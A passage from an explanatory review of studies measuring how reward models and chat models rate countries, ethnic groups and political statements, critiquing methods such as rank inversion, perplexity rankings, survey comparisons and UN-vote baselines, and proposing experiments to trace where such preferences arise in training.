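Elle's design depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. The softmax turns scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 into 37%, 33% and 30%, a much more even split than it would give for 2, 0 and −2, even though the order is the same. Scale varies widely between reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score the same words, and the variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. For a model at the low end, the softmax makes almost any set of options look evenly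 split.

Some of Elle's results may therefore have the same cause as the apparent preferences of base models in surveys. The reward models matched people with incomes below $30,000 unusually well, and near-random answers resemble those of certain groups, including people with low incomes.

Using the softmax also equates a judge's preference with public opinion, but a judge could prefer "Agree" to "Disagree" 70% of the time without 70% of any population agreeing.

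Elle's prompts list the answer options, so the order of the options could affect the scores. *One Bias After Another* found position biases in all five reward models it tested, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. Elle varied the order, labels and wording on one question, about whether robots will take over people's jobs, and found no significant difference in how the reward models ranked the answers. This is weak evidence about the other 492 questions. The Starling probe avoids the problem because its prompts don't list any options.

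Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, for example by adding a short biography to the prompt. Their scores hardly moved towards the group's opinions, although Durmus and colleagues had greatly changed a chat model's survey answers by naming a country in this way. A prompt that works on a chat model may therefore not work on a reward model.

A reward model can also appear unbiased because it doesn't understand the text. In one of Elle's tests, the context is "He is an Arab from the Middle East", and the possible continuations are that he is a pacifist, that he is probably a terrorist, and that a dog wants a walk. Three of the reward models showed no clear preference among stereotypes, their opposites and irrelevant sentences. A country test can include a similar check, such as "Tuesday has the best flag, in my opinion". If that scores as well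 as the same sentence about most countries, the country scores don't mean much.

### Longer answers and longer names

The best-known bias of reward models is toward long answers. Later papers usually cite *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) for the finding that reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of helpfulness. A correlation between length and score alone can't establish this, because long answers often contain more information.

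*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of wordiness by comparing pairs of answers that differ mainly in wordiness. A language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version to make it concise again. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than the wordy one with the original, keeps side effects of rewriting from distorting the result. Across reward models and chatbots acting as judges, the wordier version won 60.1% of the time. Formatting had a larger effect, as answers with lists won 89.5% of the time.

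Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected people's choices between the same answers, and found that reward models favored features that people, on average, slightly disliked. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested this with school maths problems, where a correct answer stays correct when it gets longer. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477, and each was paired with a wrong answer. An older reward model, built on a language model called DeBERTa, picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones picked it less often. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference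 for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

A fixed template removes most of this problem, because every country gets the same sentence. It also holds constant paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, which can raise scores according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). The template holds hedges constant too. In *One Bias After Another*, reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often on average when it began with an expression of doubt such as "I'm not entirely sure". "In my opinion" may have a similar effect on a sentence about flags, but every country's sentence includes it, so it shouldn't change the countries' order much.

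The length of the name still varies, from one word for "Chad" to five for "Democratic Republic of the Congo". A few extra tokens could affect the score of a ten-token sentence, though they would hardly matter in an essay. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length and level off after roughly 100 tokens, so template answers are short enough for length to affect their scores. That evidence may not apply to long names, because it comes from whole answers, in which extra words usually add information.

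Starling's ranking shows no obvious pattern of this kind. "United States of America" and "Trinidad and Tobago" are near the top, while "Central African Republic" is near the bottom, along with short names such as "Chad" and "Mali". A direct test would score one country under several names, such as "Britain", "the UK" and "the United Kingdom", so any difference must come from the wording.

Grammar could also affect the scores. The published ranking lists "Republic of Serbia" and "Hong Kong S.A.R.", names that few people would use in a sentence about coffee. If the researchers inserted them unchanged, Starling scored "The best coffee comes from Republic of Serbia", and the missing "the", rather than anything about Serbia, might have lowered the score.

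### Frequent words and the names of groups

A template can't control for how common a name is. Christian and colleagues found an effect of word frequency in their 2025 study, before they compared "Love" and "Freedom" in the Gemma- and Llama-based models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of the ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. Testing every possible answer is only practical for single tokens, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token answers.

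More common words tended to get higher scores. One possible reason is that positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a control for how positive each word is. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a significant preference for common words:

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
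| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

With the control, the preference for common words is most widespread for "worst". If country names behave like other words, a common name such as "France" would gain points mostly on negative questions, where scores are inverted and a high score means a bad rank. Frequency would then lower the rank of well-known countries, so it would be unlikely to explain why the United States ranks second. But this is an inference from English words in general, and a researcher would have to check it with country names.

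Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. One Gemma-based reward model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, along with "killers" and "Hitler". A Llama-based one from the same developer ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom, among fragments of computer code. Any group of people is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score for "blacks" is evidence of bias against Black people only if comparable words, such as "whites", score higher.

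Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with people's preferences. They took about 7,500 topics from a website where visitors see two topics at a time and choose which to rank higher. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they also saw pictures, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

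The researchers suspect that training against harmful answers is the cause. When judges reject an answer as hateful, it often mentions a minority, so a reward model may learn to give low scores to the names of these groups. It would then penalise praise of a group as well as abuse, so the group's name should score badly both as the greatest thing and as the worst.

Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for the two-token answers that one reward model scored lowest. "Jews" appeared in such answers for both "greatest" and "worst", each time next to a meaningless piece of computer code.

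Many single words scored badly as both the best and the worst thing ever. A few scored well as both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A reward model's score for "worst" is therefore not simply the reverse of its score for "best", although inverting the ranks on negative questions assumes it is.

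### What inverting the ranks can and can't remove

Suppose a reward model scores one country's name highest on every question. The country ranks first on the positive questions. It also ranks first on the negative questions, where inversion changes its rank to 181. With equal numbers of positive and negative questions, its mean rank is (1 + 181)/2 = 91, which is the average rank. For N countries, the result is (N + 1)/2. Inversion therefore cancels any advantage a name gets from its length, its frequency or anything else that affects both kinds of question equally.

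The Starling data isn't balanced. It has 323 positive questions and 231 negative ones, so positive questions make up 58.3% of the total. A name with rank k on every question, before inversion, ends up with a mean rank of

(323 × k + 231 × (182 − k)) / 554 = 75.9 + 0.166 × k

A name that moves up six places on every question therefore gains about one place in the final mean, so the inversion removes about five-sixths of the advantage. These are the extreme cases:

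| Treatment of the country | Rank on positive questions | Rank on negative questions, before inversion | Mean rank if balanced | Mean rank with the Starling questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always rated best, never worst | 1 | 181 | 1 | 1 |
| Name scores highest on everything | 1 | 1 | 91 | 76.1 |
| Name scores lowest on everything | 181 | 181 | 91 | 105.9 |
| Always rated worst, never best | 181 | 1 | 181 | 181 |

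If the name has a general effect that is equally strong on both kinds of question, that effect alone can only produce mean ranks between 76.1 and 105.9. The United Kingdom, at 67.6, is outside this range, as are the five lowest countries in the Gallup comparison, from Palestine at 111.9 to North Korea at 152.1. In the full ranking, 22 countries are above the United Kingdom and 33 are below Palestine. Counting those two, at least 57 of the 181 results can't come from the name effect alone.

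The evidence is weaker for countries in the middle of the ranking. India's mean rank of 84.4 could reflect a mildly favourable view of the country, but a name that averaged 51st place on both positive and negative questions would get the same result. Starling might give somewhat higher scores to sentences containing "India" without favouring India over other countries. We can't tell which explanation is right because the published mean ranks combine both kinds of question.

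The solution is to average the ranks on positive and negative questions separately. Suppose a country's average rank is 40 on positive questions and 60 on negative ones, before inversion. Half the difference, 10 places, is the country's favourability. The average of the two ranks is 50, and the advantage of the name is the 41 places between that and the midpoint of 91. A balanced mean rank would be 81, which is 10 places better than the midpoint, so it includes the favourability but not the advantage of the name.

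If "Jews" or "Somalia" scored badly in every sentence, positive or negative, a balanced test with inversion would rank the name in the middle, which would look like neutral treatment. The reward model would still be penalising any answer that mentions the name. This isn't the same as a low opinion of the country or group, but it can matter, and the combined rank alone would hide it.

Positive and negative questions need a similar mix of topics to be comparable, even when there are equal numbers of each. In the Starling data, 61 of the 109 tourism questions are negative, compared with 41 of the 132 questions on general preferences. A country that Starling scores well for tourists but badly in other ways could move up or down because of this imbalance. Matched pairs, such as "Which country has the best cuisine?" and "Which country has the worst cuisine?", would avoid the problem.

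Even with matched pairs, reluctance to insult a country can be mistaken for admiration. A judge may dislike the answer "Ethiopia has the worst cuisine" because it seems unkind to insult a poor country, and a reward model trained on such judgements would give the answer a low score. After inversion, that becomes a high score for Ethiopian food. Separate averages for positive and negative questions can help here too, because if the scores reflect only this reluctance, the country should do well on negative questions and no better than average on positive ones.

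### Other statements and other training data

Researchers have also used reward scores to measure political leanings and the treatment of ethnic groups. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. All three open reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was largest for the largest model, but the models also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

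The average hides differences between topics. The preference for left-leaning statements was strong on climate change and animal rights, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. A country's mean rank across tourism, history and food could hide similar reversals.

The two statements in a pair also differ in more than their politics, unlike two copies of a template. If GPT-3.5 tended to write more sensible or better-phrased statements for the left, the reward models could prefer those statements for their quality rather than their politics. Averaging over thousands of pairs removes random differences in quality but not a consistent one.

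Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets of everyday and scientific facts from which they had removed political content. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements higher. The researchers could not find the cause. These results show that a reward model can acquire a political leaning even when no judge has expressed a political preference. Starling's ranking of countries therefore does not necessarily mean that GPT-4, its judge, ranked them that way.

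Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, kept the answer the same and put a short statement of identity in front of it, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." They trained the reward models themselves, starting from seven language models, so they could see how the results depended on the training data.

One of these reward models, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on legal advice from Reddit, with more upvotes counting as better. It scored answers higher when they began "I am a woman." than when they began "I am a man." in 90.5% of cases, and higher with "I am black." than with "I am white." in 79.4%. Answers beginning "I am white." also scored higher than the unaltered answers in 90.6% of cases, so the model rewarded almost any personal statement over none. The unaltered answer is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how the model treats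 one group, and comparing two groups is better.

The researchers also tested whether the bias could outweigh an answer's quality, which a ranking of names can't show. With the answers unchanged, the reward model picked the one with more upvotes about 79% of the time. This fell to 61% when they put "I am a woman." in front of only the answer with fewer upvotes. The same test would work for countries. A researcher could write a good and a bad answer to a travel question, with the bad one recommending Canada and the good one Chad, then swap the countries and compare how often the reward model picks the good answer.

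The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data scored women above men and usually Black people above white people. Those trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers scored completions with no statement of identity above those with one, and "I am white." tended to score higher than "I am black."

Kumar and colleagues then asked the original language models, which had no reward training, to choose the better of two answers. Each model had its own pattern of preferences, but these patterns became similar after the models trained on the Reddit data. The preference data thus seems to explain most of this bias, although reward models can also inherit leanings from the language models they are built on.

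Adding random identity statements to both answers in the training data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, with little effect on how well the reward models judged ordinary answers. Training with statements about gender also helped with statements about race. Developers could try the same with country names.

If the preference data can reverse a bias for or against a group, it may also reverse a bias for or against a country. Ryan and colleagues tested only one reward model, Starling, which was trained on GPT-4's judgements. Running the 554 templates on reward models trained on other data would show whether a preference for the United States is common.

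## Whether a reward model's preferences reach the chat model

Users never see a reward model's scores, so Starling's ranking of countries affects them only if preference tuning passes it on to the chat model they use. In theory, tuning should pass on some of it, but Ryan and colleagues found little resemblance between the reward model's ranking and the chat model's.

### What the theory predicts

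In preference tuning with a reward model, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty based on the KL divergence keeps the model close to where it started. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the result if this works perfectly:

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. The starting probability comes from the model as it was before preference tuning. That model has usually already been fine-tuned. For Starling LM, it is OpenChat 3.5 rather than Mistral 7B.

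Suppose a model is asked which country has the best coffee, and it answers Kenya 60% of the time and Peru 40%. The reward model scores Kenya −2 and Peru −1. With β = 1, Kenya gets 0.6 × exp(−2) = 0.081 and Peru gets 0.4 × exp(−1) = 0.147. Dividing by their sum gives 36% for Kenya and 64% for Peru, so Peru is now the more likely answer. With β = 0.1, Peru rises only to 42%, and with β = 5 it rises to 99%.

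To see where the formula comes from, let q be Peru's starting probability and p its tuned probability. Training maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

p × r(Peru) + (1 − p) × r(Kenya) − (1/β) × KL(tuned, starting)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + β × (r(Peru) − r(Kenya))

Tuning therefore adds β times the reward gap to the starting log-odds. In the example, the log-odds become −0.41 + 1 = 0.59, or odds of 1.8 to 1 for Peru. A reward model that scores both countries equally doesn't change the starting preference, and if that preference is strong, a small reward gap can't reverse it.

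### Why real training can differ

The formula describes the best possible result for each prompt, but training only adjusts the model on the prompts that developers use. If none of those prompts is about coffee, the reward model never scores an answer that names Kenya or Peru, and its preference between them has no direct effect. It could still have an indirect effect, because the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. A model that learns to praise France in travel advice might also start to praise French coffee. The formula doesn't show whether training would generalise in this way.

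Rare answers are a problem even on the prompts that developers use. If the chat model names Chad once in 10,000 answers and writes a few answers per prompt, the reward model will probably never score that answer. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, possibly well before the chat model reaches the optimum.

### Country rankings before and after tuning

Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again by the perplexity of nine language models on the sentences they had given to the reward model. Four of the models were Llama 2 and its descendants, and five were Mistral 7B and its descendants. The rankings within each family stayed very similar from the base model through fine-tuning to preference tuning. The Starling reward model's ranking correlated poorly with all nine, including the ranking from Starling LM, which the reward model had helped to train.

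They conclude that pre-training determines a model's preferences on topics that don't come up in preference tuning. This is plausible, but one would have to search Nectar, the dataset used for Starling's preference tuning, to know how often it includes questions about countries.

The comparison also has a flaw, because the formula predicts how probabilities change, not what they end up as. Here is an invented example with β = 1 and, for simplicity, Z = 1:

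| "… has the best coffee" | France | Kenya | Chad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability before tuning | −20.0 | −24.0 | −27.0 |
| Reward | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Log-probability after tuning | −20.5 | −23.0 | −26.5 |
| Place by reward | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Place by probability, before and after | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each log-probability changed by exactly the reward, so the reward reached the model in full. But the countries are in the same order as before, with France still first because its name is so common, and the correlation between this order and the reward model's is −0.5. Perplexity ranks and reward ranks are therefore not directly comparable, and a low correlation between them is weak evidence that the reward had no effect.

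Common names could also explain part of the similarity within families, because related models share most of their training text and usually split names into the same tokens. Inverting the ranks on negative questions would remove most, but not all, of this effect.

A better test would compare each country's reward with the change in its log-probability from OpenChat 3.5 to Starling LM. The name's frequency is nearly the same before and after, so it mostly cancels. Christian and colleagues developed a suitable measure, which multiplies the change in a token's log-probability by the average of its two probabilities, so that tokens neither model would write don't dominate the results. A country that goes from 10% to 20% scores 0.15 × 0.69, or about 0.10, while a meaningless token that becomes a thousand times as likely, from one in a billion to one in a million, scores almost 0. To check the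 measure, they trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", and those ten words scored highest.

### Survey answers move towards Americans'

Post-training did change the models' survey answers. Ryan and colleagues took the country with the most responses from each of seven regions and kept the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven had answered. For each model, they subtracted its similarity to another country's people from its similarity to Americans. These are the differences for Llama 2, in percentage points:

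| Americans compared with | Base model | Chat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jordanians | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| Chinese people | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| Nigerians | −2.5 | +3.5 |

The differences from Germans and Australians didn't change significantly. Results for the other models were similar, and those for two Chinese-made models, Qwen 1.5 and Yi, were mostly in the same direction. Yi's answers also moved towards Americans' relative to those of people in the three non-Western countries. Its developer had only fine-tuned it, so a reward model can't have caused that shift.

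*Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency phone number is. The models tended to give answers that are right for the United States, even when questioned in other languages, and chat models did so more than their base models. This is a default assumption about where the user lives, which is different from sharing Americans' opinions.

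The survey shift and the stable country rankings are compatible. A model's answers about alcohol or religion can move closer to Americans' answers without changing the probability it assigns to a sentence about Kenyan coffee. The two methods also measure different probabilities. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, which can greatly change the probabilities of A, B and C after a survey question, but there is little reason to expect it to change the probability of the word "France". Some of the survey shift may also come from base models answering almost at random.

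If American judges caused the shift, judges from other countries should cause a different one. One small experiment tested this by preference-tuning four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model on neutral conversations, each with feedback from people in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). On questions from GlobalOpinionQA, none of the four models was reliably closer to its own raters' country. All of them were closer to Americans and Britons (similarity of about 0.74) than to Chileans and Mexicans (0.70 to 0.72), as one would expect if they had kept their original opinions.

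This result deserves little weight. It appeared only in a forum post, which the forum automatically rejected as reliant on AI-written text. The model was small, with half a billion parameters, and each copy was trained on only about 600 pairs of answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Reward models start with leanings of their own

A reward model's preferences don't all come from its judges. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and had each copy score possible answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. They compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success", with the scores for words about relationships, such as "family".

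The Llama-based model ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based one did, and the Gemma-based model ranked relationship words higher. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, then stopped narrowing. Training on more data reduced the gap further, and about 100,000 pairs of answers removed most of it. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama-based one after that much training. Two reward models from another developer differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved features of the original language models.

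The starting model's opinion can thus enter the formula twice, once as the starting probability and once through the reward. Suppose a model prefers "Love" to "Freedom" by 1 log-odds, and a reward model built on the same language model has inherited a reward gap of 0.5 in favor of "Love". With β = 1, the tuned model prefers "Love" by 1.5 log-odds, even though no judge expressed a preference between the two words.

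None of these tests involved countries, but their results make it harder to believe that base models have no preferences. The base versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference between achievement and relationship words in their next-token probabilities. Bladon and Bent, by contrast, found almost no preference between countries in most base models and clear preferences in several chat models. At least three explanations could reconcile these results.

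### Fine-tuning or preference tuning

The studies may be about different stages of post-training. Bladon and Bent compared base models with finished chat models, so their results can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of preference tuning. If fine-tuning created Qwen's preference for China, a reward model may not have contributed to it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o labelled each free-text answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, with most of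 the change in the first 9% of training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, it became 15 points more supportive. Of the relevant answers in each dataset, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets had less effect. One of them was UltraFeedback, which Zephyr and Tülu 2, two of the chat models in Ryan and colleagues' study, were also trained on. On climate change, however, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 points with PPO, which uses a reward model, and by 27 points with SimPO, which doesn't. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which understates them for some topics.

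They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ mostly in style. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO, which trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers, raised support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15 points and PPO by 0. PPO changed the model more when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as the formula predicts. A reward model's preferences about Peru should therefore matter most when the training answers differ in how they treat Peru and the penalty is weak.

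Other biases appear at other stages. Several studies use OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the model after each stage of training. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), age bias in hiring grew during fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a preference for harmless options appeared during preference tuning in one OLMo model, but never in a sister model whose preference data compared strong and weak reasoning instead of chat answers. Since no single stage is responsible for every bias, the stage responsible for bias about countries has to be measured.

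However, training stage alone can't explain why the country results differ. Ryan and colleagues' rankings barely changed during fine-tuning or preference tuning, while the forced choices changed a lot somewhere between the base model and the chat model.

### Probabilities of sentences or answers to questions

The methods also differ, and this explanation has better support. Studies that compare the probabilities of fixed sentences tend to find that biases form early and then change little. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. It used pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The country is the same in both, so the frequency of its name cancels out. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply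 in the first 7% of pre-training. It then stayed roughly level overall through all later stages, with small shifts for some kinds of bias.

The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, so it can miss changes in how strongly the model prefers it. If a model's preference for "lazy" grew from 55% against 45% to 95% against 5%, the score would stay the same.

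Studies of what models write find more change. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.8 times after preference tuning and 3.1 times after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. If half the workers in the base model's stories had been women, the share after each stage would be 70%, 73% and 76%. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change.

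The first of these steps is hard to interpret, because the base model had to continue an unfinished description while the later versions followed an instruction. The later steps used the same prompts and still show an increase.

The country results fit this pattern, since sentence probabilities were stable in Ryan and colleagues' study and choices changed in Bladon and Bent's. But the studies also differ in their models and topics. Few of Ryan and colleagues' questions concerned geopolitics, and a developer could change a model's answers about border disputes without changing its answers about coffee.

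### Base models that can't show a preference

Bladon and Bent can't rule out the remaining explanation, which is that base models do have preferences between countries but a forced choice doesn't reveal them. Post-training may have created the preferences, or it may have taught the models to answer in a way that reveals them.

Bladon and Bent think Qwen's results favour the first reading, because the chat model's score of +2.91 shows that the test can detect a preference in that family. But that score only shows that the test works on the chat model. High option coverage doesn't settle the matter either. Qwen's base model gave nearly all its probability to A and B, but so would a model that ignored the story and split its probability evenly between them.

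A simple check would be to give a base model stories with an obvious answer, such as one where country A bombs a hospital and country B sends doctors. If the log-odds stay near zero, the model isn't using the story, and its neutrality about China is uninformative. If they move far from zero, its neutrality is more convincing.

Bladon and Bent ruled out one simpler cause. The chat models' prompts began with a sentence about valid perspectives on both sides, and the base models' prompts didn't. The difference between the two Qwen models stayed between 3.20 and 3.35 whether both got this sentence, neither did, or only the chat model did.

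Current evidence shows that post-training changes which country some models choose in a dispute, but it is unclear whether post-training creates the underlying preference. Differences between the methods probably explain much of the conflict with the perplexity rankings. There is little evidence that reward models in particular are the cause.

### The experiment that would decide

Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on models like OLMo at each stage of training. This would show when the choices change, but not whether fine-tuning creates a preference or only makes an existing one measurable. To find out, a researcher could fine-tune a copy of the base model on lettered questions about arithmetic and grammar. The copy would learn the answer format but nothing about China, so any preference it then showed in the disputes was probably already in the base model.

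The researcher would give every version the same disputes in the same format, including some with obvious answers. They would also compare the probabilities of sentences such as "China is a friendly country" and "China is a hostile country". The possible origins predict different results:

| Origin of the preference | Sentence pairs, base model | Disputes, after format training only | Disputes, after the developer's fine-tuning | Disputes, after preference tuning |
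| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Fine-tuning | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Preference tuning | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

If the sentence pairs show a preference in the base model but the disputes show none after format training, the two methods probably measure different things.

To test the reward model itself, a researcher would start from the same fine-tuned model and run preference tuning twice with one reward model, once with questions that compare countries among the prompts and once without. For pairs of countries that appeared in neither run, they would plot the change in log-odds against each pair's reward gap. If the reward carries over fully to new countries, the points should lie on a line with slope β. A slope near zero in both runs would mean that the reward model's preferences don't spread beyond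 the countries in the prompts. A clearly positive slope only in the run with country questions would support Ryan and colleagues' explanation for Starling.

OLMo may have no strong preference between countries, leaving little to trace. Qwen 2.5 does have a strong preference, but Bladon and Bent had only its base and finished chat versions to compare. The format training needs only the base model, so researchers could try that part on Qwen first.

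## Checking a result before reporting it

Suppose a test shows that a model rates country A below country B. The researcher has balanced the order of the options, checked option coverage and corrected for how common each name is. The gap could still have causes other than how the model treats the two countries, so these checks apply whichever method produced it:

| Check | What to ask | What failure looks like |
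| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual baseline | Would an accurate answer also put A lower? | The gap is no larger than the real difference |
| Prompt language | Do people who write in other languages get the same result? | The gap shrinks or reverses in translation |
| Model origin | Do models from other countries rate A the same way? | Models from everywhere share the gap, so the developer's country can't explain it |
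| Agreement between methods | Does a second method, used on the same cases, give the same order? | The countries change places |
| Stability | Do new wordings of the same task give the same result? | The gap depends on the wording |

### Comparing ratings with the facts

A model that rates North Korea's elections as less free than Norway's isn't biased against North Korea. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguished bias as distance from an ideal in which every group gets the same treatment, which suits most questions about people, from bias as distance from reality, where each country has its own correct answer. They chose the second standard and looked for the correct answers in 722 UN Security Council records, including 66 drafts that the Council did not adopt. They tested four models on the five permanent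 members, each of which can veto a resolution.

A country's actual vote is the clearest baseline. The model votes on the 66 failed drafts as a representative of France, for example. It scores +1 if it supports a draft that France opposed and −1 if it opposes one that France supported, with half a point when either vote is an abstention. All four models made the United States, Britain and France look more supportive than they were, with totals of 13 to 25. GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, while the other models scored slightly above zero for China and close to zero for Russia.

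Even this baseline isn't fully neutral. A model that votes in favour of everything scores +20 for a country that opposed 20 drafts and +5 for one that opposed five, although it treats both the same. The models probably lean towards voting in favour, because they also overestimated the support of ten elected Council members in 38 of 40 cases, but this lean can't explain GPT-4o-mini's −30. Subtracting the score of a model that always votes in favour would remove the effect.

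In another test, the model reads an adopted resolution, is falsely told that a permanent member vetoed it, and has to name the member most likely to have done so. Mistral named Russia 89% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini named the United States 60% of the time. Choi and colleagues count every such answer as bias because nobody vetoed these resolutions, but the prompt forces the model to name someone. Between 1990 and 2024, Russia cast the most vetoes and Britain and France cast none, so a well-informed model would often name Russia and almost never Britain. By the researchers' own definition of bias, each country's actual share of vetoes would be a better baseline.

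The hardest baseline to construct is for opinions, such as which of two countries is more "uncooperative". Choi and colleagues rank the five countries by their votes on the failed drafts:

- a vote in favour earns 0.5 × (1 − s)
- an abstention earns 0
- a vote against earns −1 × s

Here s is the share of drafts on a subject that the country helped to write, and a small minimum keeps both multipliers above zero. A language model decides which subjects each draft concerns, and the scores are weighted accordingly. The idea is that a country's support for its own draft is partly self-interested, while its opposition is a strong signal.

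However, s is an average for the country, so it also changes the value of votes on drafts that others wrote. Suppose two countries each support five drafts and oppose five. If the first helped write 10% of the drafts, it scores 5 × 0.45 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.75. If the second helped write half of them, it scores 5 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.25. The country that writes fewer drafts looks far more cooperative, even though both voted the same way.

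This probably helps China, which traditionally drafts few resolutions. China comes first in six of the seven subject areas, including human rights, where the United States comes last. A model that ranks Britain above China on human rights therefore counts as biased. The baseline also leaves out cooperation on adopted resolutions and treats support for any draft as good, whatever it would do.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the models lean against China and Russia and towards the three Western members. The vote test gives some support for the lean towards the Western members. The apparent bias against China in the opinion tests depends heavily on the formula, so it is worth recalculating the ranking without s to see whether China's position changes.

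### The language of the prompt

A result in English may not hold for people who use the same model in another language. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages and ten times each. The statements form ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian claim on the same topic. The score, from −100 to 100, is the average agreement with the pro-Russian claims minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so a general tendency to agree cancels out.

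The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Chupilkin also gave each country the average score of its official languages, and the mean across countries was −47.9. The Russian score is about 3 points from that mean and the Ukrainian score about 23, so most of the gap between them comes from unusually pro-Ukrainian answers in Ukrainian.

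The score closest to zero was −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. This could reflect pro-Russian text in the training data, but it could also mean that the models understand Sango poorly. A model that understood nothing would agree equally with both sides and score 0. Translation errors could also push scores toward 0, and the translations were only checked automatically. Adding obviously true or false statements, such as "Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine", would show how well the models understand each language. Poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for the gap between Swedish and Mandarin, because both languages have plenty of training text.

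Countries with more pro-Russian scores also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), to support Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and to give it less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors). The published 95% interval for public opinion runs from 0.44 to 0.62, but it holds the set of countries fixed. An interval that treats the 35 countries as a sample is much wider, from about 0.29 to 0.76. The correlations don't show why the scores differ. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda entered the training data but didn't trace any.

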